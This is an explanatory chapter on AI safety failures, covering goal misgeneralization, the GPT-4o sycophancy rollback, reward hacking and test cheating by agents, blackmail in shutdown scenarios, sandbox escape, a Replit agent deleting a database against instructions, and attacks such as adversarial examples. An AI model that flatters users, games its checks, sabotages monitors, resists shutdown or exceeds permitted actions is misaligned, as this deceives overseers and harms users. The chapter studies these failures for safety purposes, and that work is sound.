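A model can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The program was rewarded for getting the coin, as the researchers intended. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the program mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

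"Get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same score on every training level, so nothing in the training favoured one over the other. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a goal that fits the training data but is not the one its developers intended. Distribution shift usually just makes a model perform worse, as a sign reader does in snow, but the game program was still good at jumping over obstacles and used that skill to go to the wrong place.

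A badly written objective and a misgeneralised goal need different tests. To find a bad objective, a developer can have someone judge the highest-scoring outputs from the training conditions without seeing the scores. The CoinRun program would pass that test, because its best training runs all ended with the coin. To catch it, a developer has to identify other goals that fit the training data and build a situation where they lead to different behaviour, for example by moving the coin. But testing a flattering chatbot in new situations would not expose the problem if the developer kept scoring its answers with the same $R$, since users elsewhere like flattery too.

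Developers have to rewrite a bad objective, but they can address a misgeneralised goal with more varied training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in as few as 2 percent of the training levels made the program miss it less often. Knowing what to vary is the hard part, and nobody can list every coincidence in the training data of a model that does thousands of different tasks.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

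In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The release ran from Thursday 24 April to the next day. By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

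OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals and decides how much weight each gets. Each signal scores a quality such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's use of feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

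A little arithmetic shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Say the primary signal gives a sound reply 8 and a flattering one 4, while users rate them 6 and 9 as before, and let $w$ be the weight on users' ratings:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{users}}$$

At $w = 0.5$, the sound reply scores 7.0 and the flattering one 6.5. Raising $w$ to 0.55 leaves the sound reply ahead, by 6.9 to 6.75, so a developer who tests that change alone will see nothing wrong. A second increase of the same size brings $w$ to 0.6, and the flattering reply then scores higher, by 7.0 to 6.8. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so this example shows only how the failure could have happened.

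The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data accurately recorded what people liked at the moment they clicked, so it was not corrupt. OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The update had gone through several kinds of test before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that governed releases measured sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and no malicious user was involved here. In a trial with a small share of the public, people seemed to like the new model. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which were close to the signal that had helped to cause the problem and had the same weakness.

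The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it says was the wrong call.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when the evidence is only qualitative. It planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish fuller release notes. It also said it would revise its feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy than a thumbs-up but still imperfect, since people can be satisfied for months with advice that is bad for them. All of this comes from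 the company's own account, written within a week of the withdrawal, which includes no experiment that removes one change at a time to find out which caused the problem.

### Models that cheat on their tests

The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that switches off its own vision so as to find no mess was hypothetical, but by 2025 there were real cases of the same kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave models programming and research tasks and described their behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of the examples involve OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism that would have allowed accurate timing. In another task, it redefined "equals" so that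 every comparison with the right answer came out true.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set called RE-Bench, where o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task. The model could read the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks, which may have made the loopholes easier to find. Those tasks were also harder, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

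The o3 cases are hard to explain as misunderstandings. METR asked o3 ten times whether one plan to cheat fitted the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time. Human experts were paid according to their scores on the same kinds of task, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

The true rates of cheating may be higher, because each of METR's two detection methods can miss cases. METR inspected suspiciously high scores and had another model read the records. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, two cases were found by both methods, two only by reading the records, and one only by checking the scores. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR counted this as cheating, though it was not sure that it should. These runs are evidence of habits that o3 probably picked up during training, when cheating was rewarded.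 The runs themselves were not cases of training going wrong, because METR's scores never fed back into the model.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat was to make a program quit early with a success signal, so that failed tests appeared to pass.

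At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its aims. When the team asked it to work on the study's own code, it tried in 12 percent of runs to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code, except that here the scoring rewarded bad behaviour and no one supplied examples of it for the model to copy in its answers.

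Safety training with ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated as much as ever, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent, presumably because cheating with permission no longer implied anything about what sort of assistant it was. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and told the model about them in advance.

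Cheating can also spread between models with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see their teammates' work. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. The figure was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The 33 percent figure needs care because an agent told that passing the tests is enough might reasonably think that is the job, but this does not explain why so many copied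 a cheat labelled as rejected.

### How common cheating was in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the widest comparison so far, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios are ordinary tasks, which the company keeps private so they cannot end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant ran five times.

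| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The most useful result is the spread in cheating rates, from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, among models from companies that all use reinforcement learning. This shows that reinforcement learning does not make cheating unavoidable. Small differences are less informative. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its place relative to models with similar rates is uncertain. Even a low rate matters for an agent that works all day. At 0.8 percent a task, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 independent tasks is $1 - 0.992^{100}$,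 or about 55 percent.

Gray Swan also defines "cheating" broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example that Faisal gives, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which is bad behaviour but does not appear to be an attempt to get a higher score. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts leaving a task's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule as cheating. It treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, and also warns that it may have missed cases. Rates from different organisations are therefore not comparable, and Gray Swan's are best used to compare the models on its own list. Gray Swan pays for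 its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

An AI system that cheats on a test can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Changing the score, or telling the model not to cheat

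The most direct remedy is to improve $R$. METR recommends using a monitor to find cheats and then closing the loopholes in the scoring code, so that cheating no longer raises the score. Each loophole takes work to close, and the method helps only where someone can tell a cheat from a clever solution.

If a developer skips the repair and penalises the model whenever the monitor catches it, the monitor becomes part of $R$, and so a proxy itself. In the flattery example, suppose that a monitor catches nine flattering replies in ten and scores them zero. The rest make up 0.1 percent of all replies and still have the top rating. Picking the best of 1,000 now yields flattery 63 percent of the time, just as picking the best of 100 did without the monitor, and all of it is the kind the monitor misses. METR cites experiments at OpenAI in which training against cheating sometimes produced subtler cheating,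 so it would want closer checks if the obvious kind disappeared. This is also a reason to read the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table with some caution, since they could reflect either honest models or better-hidden cheating.

Hidden cheating is also getting harder to rule out. In 2025 METR could confirm that o3 was reward hacking because the model described what it was doing in its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The team is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

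Adding instructions takes less work than retraining a model, but the results are mixed. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it, with 20 runs for each wording. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports better results from the security company Dreadnode, which gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, and it cut cheating from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent. Part of the drop may have come from clarifying what counts as cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest rules, and four cheated more with the added instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted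 from web searches towards probing the test system itself.

### Varied tests, and training on reasons

A test for sycophancy would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when its release process had none. Once a failure has a good test, reducing it can be fairly quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public tests, and a developer has to notice a new failure first.

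A test also loses value once developers train on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe this problem with Anthropic's Claude 4 models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one of their fictional scenarios, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail. The team mainly blames the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user, whereas the scenario gave the model tools and let it act. The models could have learned more than one lesson from those conversations. They behaved even worse in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that they had learned how Claude behaves in a chat more than how an AI ought to behave.

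Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 percent to 15 percent, averaged over blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as many examples.

In the most efficient training set, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave considered advice, with no scenarios like those in the blackmail test. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus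 4.5. The developers could no longer infer much about the rest of its behaviour from its low score on the blackmail test.

The model improved faster on the scenarios when the training conversations were more varied, even if the variety came from descriptions of tools it never needed. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why these methods work. They tried them mostly on small and mid-sized models, and they warn that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

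Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account from the same company, in which alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that generalized best, and they too found that training on plain examples of good behaviour often fails to generalize. Lindsey's assessment suggests that the better methods have not removed the problem.

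Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour also leaves the training objective unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it. After training on a great deal of good advice about ethics, a model can still be trained on programming tasks where it gets full marks for faking a pass.

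## Faults in the system built around the model

Besides choosing an objective, the designers of an AI system must decide which conditions to test the model in, how its outputs reach the rest of the system, what it may change without human approval, and who will intervene when it is wrong. A poor decision on any of these can cause a failure even if the objective is sound.

### What a test score leaves out

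Distribution shift is a gap between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The mix of conditions may change, as it does when winter comes. Something new may appear, such as a sign design that isn't in any training photograph. The right answer for the same picture can also change if a new law gives an old sign a different meaning.

A high test score can hide the problem because it is an average, weighted by whatever mix the test happened to contain. Suppose a sign reader is right about 99 percent of signs in clear weather and 70 percent in snow. If a share $s$ of the signs it meets are in snow, its overall accuracy is

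$$A(s) = 0.99(1-s) + 0.70s = 0.99 - 0.29s$$

| Share of signs in snow | Overall accuracy | Errors per 1,000 signs | Share of errors that occur in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.4% | 16 | 38% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 39 | 77% |
| 30% | 90.3% | 97 | 93% |
| 60% | 81.6% | 184 | 98% |

A developer will report 98.4 percent accuracy if 2 percent of the test photographs show snowy signs. In a month when 30 percent of signs are snowy, the same model makes six times as many mistakes.

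The average can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Another model that scores 98 percent in clear weather and 90 percent in snow gets 97.8 percent on the same test and ranks below the first, even though it is the better choice wherever more than about 5 percent of signs are seen in snow.

Testers can score each condition separately, as Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* suggests for rare cases that barely affect the overall figure. This requires enough pictures of each condition. If 2 percent of 1,000 test photographs show snow, there are only 20 snowy ones, and getting 14 of them right is consistent with a true accuracy from about 48 to 85 percent.

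After release, nobody labels the signs a car passes, so developers can't directly measure a drop in accuracy when the weather changes. They can still monitor the inputs and estimate accuracy from them, provided they measured accuracy on snowy pictures beforehand. For example, if a model is 70 percent accurate on snowy pictures and 99 percent accurate on the rest, its expected accuracy is 90.3 percent when 30 percent of the pictures are snowy.

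Measured losses in performance vary widely. The benchmark sign detectors described earlier did much worse in severe conditions, but Qualcomm's system did no worse in snow. For language models, the change in conditions is often a change in the kind of work, such as from chatting to using tools. Results like these do not carry over to other systems, so developers have to measure the losses in their own.

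### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Hard braking at any point in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

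| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and staying still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
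| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system used the classification to predict where she would go. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without a history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted a moment longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. Even the label "pedestrian" would have helped only if it had lasted long enough to build up a history, because the software did not give people outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing, although Uber trained its human operators on a closed course to expect jaywalkers.

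The system in Uber's test car recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The fear was understandable, since in 25 of 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say that sudden braking was the cause. The pause was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alert when the pause began.

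After that second, another rule allowed the system to brake hard only if doing so could prevent a collision, and by then it was too late. The car sounded a warning, planned a gradual slowdown, and hit her at 39 mph.

A rough calculation suggests that the car might have stopped in time without these rules. With 1.2 seconds left, it was doing 43 mph and had about 22 metres to go. Its stopping distance, $v^2/2a$, was about 21 metres at the 0.92 g that police judged it capable of on that road, and about 27 metres at the 0.71 g that Uber allowed. Braking immediately at Uber's limit would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. These figures assume the best case, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber's software limited how fast they could do so.

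The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

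The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

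About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. If the operator counts as part of the system, her inattention was a foreseeable fault in it, and Uber had removed most of the other protections against that fault.

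### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas runs a home-care programme for disabled people under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Assessors used to interview each person and decide how many hours of help to provide. In 2016 an algorithm began setting the hours from a health questionnaire, and many people whose condition had not changed lost much of their care.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study of incident reports, describes how the software mishandled major conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such cases, adds that small changes in the input reportedly produced wildly different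 results.

The state had records of each person's hours from the year before and could have compared them with the new ones. This would have identified people whose needs had not changed but who were now getting far less care. The comparison alone could not have proved an error, because the state might have intended some cuts, but it would have shown which files to review.

Idaho had a similar dispute after a new formula, introduced around 2011, cut some people's funds by as much as 42 percent. According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A court case revealed that the state had started with deeply flawed data, discarded most of it, and built the formula on the rest. The fault was at least partly one of corrupted data, but secrecy made it harder to find.

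Operators of automated systems still miss large errors. Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reports that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, fined the English-language test IELTS £875,000 in June 2026 after problems with an automated system led to wrong marks on nearly 100,000 tests.

### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a production database, which stores the real data of a running product. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

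*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a catalogue of 487 public records about AI agents. In 92 of the records, an agent failed without any attacker involved, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues treat such events as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with the credentials, tools and authority people have given it.

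In the Replit case, people told the agent not to change anything but left it able to delete the database. Instructions alone are weak protection, as the experiments on cheating showed. Without the necessary credentials, the agent could not have deleted the database even if it had ignored every instruction.

### When the supervisor agrees with the machine

The NTSB attributes the Tempe operator's distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A more reliable driving system increases this complacency because the operator sees fewer failures.

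Even attentive supervisors can show *automation bias*, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. Hoffmann's main example is the English tests that people took to get British visas. In February 2014 the BBC exposed organised cheating at two test centres, where stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates. ETS, which ran the test, used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice under different names, and two listeners checked each match. In Hoffmann's account, the software flagged 97 percent of recordings, which should have looked wrong, but the listeners still declared more than half of them invalid.

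The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives different figures. The software flagged 88 percent of about 66,000 tests taken in Britain and abroad. The 97 percent is the share of British tests that ETS classed as invalid (58 percent) or questionable (39 percent) after the listeners had finished and it had reviewed the pattern at each centre.

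The listeners rejected 42 percent of the matches, which weakens the case for automation bias. The National Audit Office also concluded that large-scale cheating was likely, because marks on the suspect tests were unusually high and many invalid results came from centres that had been successfully prosecuted. If most of the flagged recordings came from stand-ins, the listeners were right to confirm many of them.

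Nobody knew how often the human listeners confirmed a false match. ETS had never used the software on this test and ran no pilot or control group for it. In 2016 an expert for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, estimated that well under 1 percent of people had been wrongly accused, based on a 2 percent error rate in a pilot on a similar test. But if only 2 percent of the software's 58,464 flags were wrong, about 95 percent of the flags the listeners rejected must have been right. Either the listeners were extremely cautious or the software did much worse than in the pilot. An expert for the National Union of Students thought the software could be wrong in up to 20 percent of cases and human listeners in up to 30 percent.

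A second listener helps less if both know the software has found a match. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm one false match in 100. If knowing about the software's match sways them on the same recordings, that rate can approach one in ten.

Automation bias better describes how the Home Office behaved. Five officials with no expertise in the technology visited ETS to learn about the process, and they accepted ETS's assurance that the technology was suitable. For two years the department revoked the visas of people with invalid results without seeking an expert opinion. At least 11,000 people who had taken the test left the country, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. Of the first 385 appeals that the Home Office lost, the person proved their innocence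 in 17 percent, and cheating was not proven in another 57 percent.

Some supervisors cannot overrule a machine without risk to themselves, even when they doubt it. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, which gives US doctors a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with severe pain have trouble getting medicine they need.

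### Hazard analysis and realistic tests

A *hazard* is a condition in which an accident can happen, such as a car moving at speed while failing to recognise a person ahead. *Safety* divides hazard analysis into four steps: identifying the hazards, looking for their possible causes, designing a protection against each, and gathering evidence that the protections work. Analysts can work forwards from a possible mistake, for example by asking what happens if a pedestrian's classification keeps changing, or backwards from the hazard to everything that could cause it.

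Working backwards shows how much each protection contributes. Let $p$ be the chance that the driving system fails to brake for someone crossing, $b$ the chance that the backup braking does not prevent a collision, and $h$ the chance that the operator is looking away. If these are independent, the chance of a collision is

$$P = p \times b \times h$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), $b$ is 0.15, from Volvo's simulation, and $h$ is 0.34, from the operator's glances, the risk is about 1 in 20,000 for each person crossing. Switching off the backup braking makes $b$ equal to 1 and raises the risk to about 1 in 2,900. The factors are not independent, however. Operators tend to watch less carefully as $p$ falls, so halving $p$ reduces the risk by less than half.

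Hazard analysis would probably have prevented the Tempe crash, because the one-second pause and the disabled Volvo braking were deliberate choices that a reviewer could have challenged. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager to challenge them. Hazard analysis doesn't guarantee safety, however, because analysts can miss a hazard.

The best protection in Arkansas would have been to test the algorithm in real conditions. The state could have run it alongside its assessors for a few months and investigated the largest disagreements before changing anyone's care. Uber was already testing in real conditions in Tempe, where its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. It is safer to test in simulation first, then on a closed track, and then on public roads. After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds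 before the original impact and braked in time. A similar simulation before the crash could have exposed the fault without endangering anyone.

Tests for agents can miss failures that don't involve an attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, and found that every case begins with an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database during ordinary use.

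### Permissions, reversal and attention

Limited permissions would have prevented the Replit deletion, because an agent that can read the live database but write only to a copy cannot delete the original. But somebody then has to approve each change and transfer it to the live database, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless changes may stop reading them.

Incident records do not establish how well approval works. In Kumar and colleagues' records of actions by generative AI agents, real harm occurred in 8 percent of cases where the agent needed approval and 54 percent of cases where it was fully autonomous. But almost all the approval cases are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported, while the autonomous cases include many more events from actual use. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show an effect of autonomy.

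Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes, though some harms, such as the pedestrian's death in Tempe, cannot be undone. A recent backup would have limited the Replit loss to work done since then, as long as the agent could not delete the backup too. Arkansas could have kept people on their previous hours until someone had reviewed any large cut, which would have protected them even before anyone found the error. In the English-test case, the Home Office could have let people stay while they appealed. British courts ruled in December 2017 that appeals from abroad did not adequately protect people's rights.

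Oversight also has to suit the people doing it. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Either change might have prevented the collision, since the operator had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before it. Warnings have to come early enough for the driver to act. Hoffmann cites a US regulator's investigation that found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system returned control less than one second before impact.

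ETS could have tested its listeners by mixing 500 pairs of recordings known to come from different people in with the real cases. If both listeners had confirmed five of those pairs as matches, the rate of false matches would have been about 1 percent. The Home Office would then have had an estimate of the error rate before it revoked visas, although the test would not have corrected any individual result.

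Explaining a system's output to the people who supervise it is a less certain remedy. Hoffmann reports that explanations sometimes make people rely on the system even more. People who know more about AI can make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which also makes their decisions less accurate.

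## Attacks on AI systems in use

Many attacks on machine learning systems do not require breaking into a closed part of a computer by stealing a password or exploiting a bug. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint effort by Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and classifies seven of them as not violating the traditional technical notion of access.

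| Attack | Violates access rules? |
|---|---|
| Altering an input so that the model gets it wrong | No |
| Contaminating the training data | No |
| Recovering private features of the data from the model's answers | No |
| Finding out whether a certain record was in the training data | No |
| Copying a model by asking it many questions | No |
| Making a model do a task it was not built for | No |
| Fooling a model with a physical object | No |
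| A supplier recovering its customer's training data | Yes |
| Tampering with a model that others will download | Yes |
| A supplier building a backdoor into a model | Yes |
| Exploiting a bug in the software around the model | Yes |

In the seven cases marked "no", attackers use the system much as anyone else would, by uploading a picture, asking a question or posting a message. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, so anyone with a Twitter account could corrupt it. Some of the cases marked "yes" are less clear than they appear in the table. A supplier that plants a backdoor had permission to build the model, so whether it broke a rule may depend on the contract.

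If AI safety means preventing failures from corrupted data, poor design and hacking, "hacking" has to mean any deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave or give up something it should protect, with or without a break-in. Passwords and access logs offer little protection against an attacker who is also a legitimate user. It may also be hard to tell an attack from an accident by examining the input, since mud can cover the same part of a road sign as an attacker's sticker.

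### What attackers want, know and can reach

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Attackers may want to stop other people from using a system, make it produce wrong or harmful output, or learn private information from it. With generative models, which produce text or images, they may also want to get past the provider's limits on the model's output. This is called a jailbreak, and the attacker is usually the user.

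In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal settings, while a *black-box* attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the answers. Most outsiders can only carry out black-box attacks. Developers also run white-box tests, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker does not rely on secrecy.

| Family | Typical goal | Point of entry | Knowledge needed |
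|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong answer to a chosen input | The input itself | Anything from the model's answers to its full settings |
| Prompt injection | Control of an assistant, or its user's data | Emails, web pages and files that the assistant reads | Often only what the assistant does |
| Theft | A copy of the model, or facts about its training data | Ordinary questions | Often only the model's answers |
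| Supply-chain compromise | Hidden behaviour in somebody else's product | A model, dataset or program before delivery | Often full, because the attacker made or altered the part |

### How tiny changes add up

Evasion attacks use adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong. As with the sticker on the stop sign, the attacker looks for the alteration $\delta$ that makes the penalty $\ell$ as large as possible:

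$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the alteration, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed.

Take a very simple sign reader that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "stop". The picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain stop sign scores 0.8. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is too little for a person to notice. The best attack darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by

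$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1$$

The score falls to −0.2, and the reader no longer sees a stop sign.

Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. Aiming them makes the effect 100 times as large. That factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be 1,000 for a picture with a million pixels. Aimed errors in training data do more damage than random ones for a similar reason.

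A straight-line approximation of an image model is often good enough for very small changes, even though real models are not linear. A white-box attacker calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the penalty, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. A black-box attacker can estimate these directions from the model's outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also prepare the attack on a substitute model, but this seldom worked on the commercial sign readers that Wang and colleagues tested.

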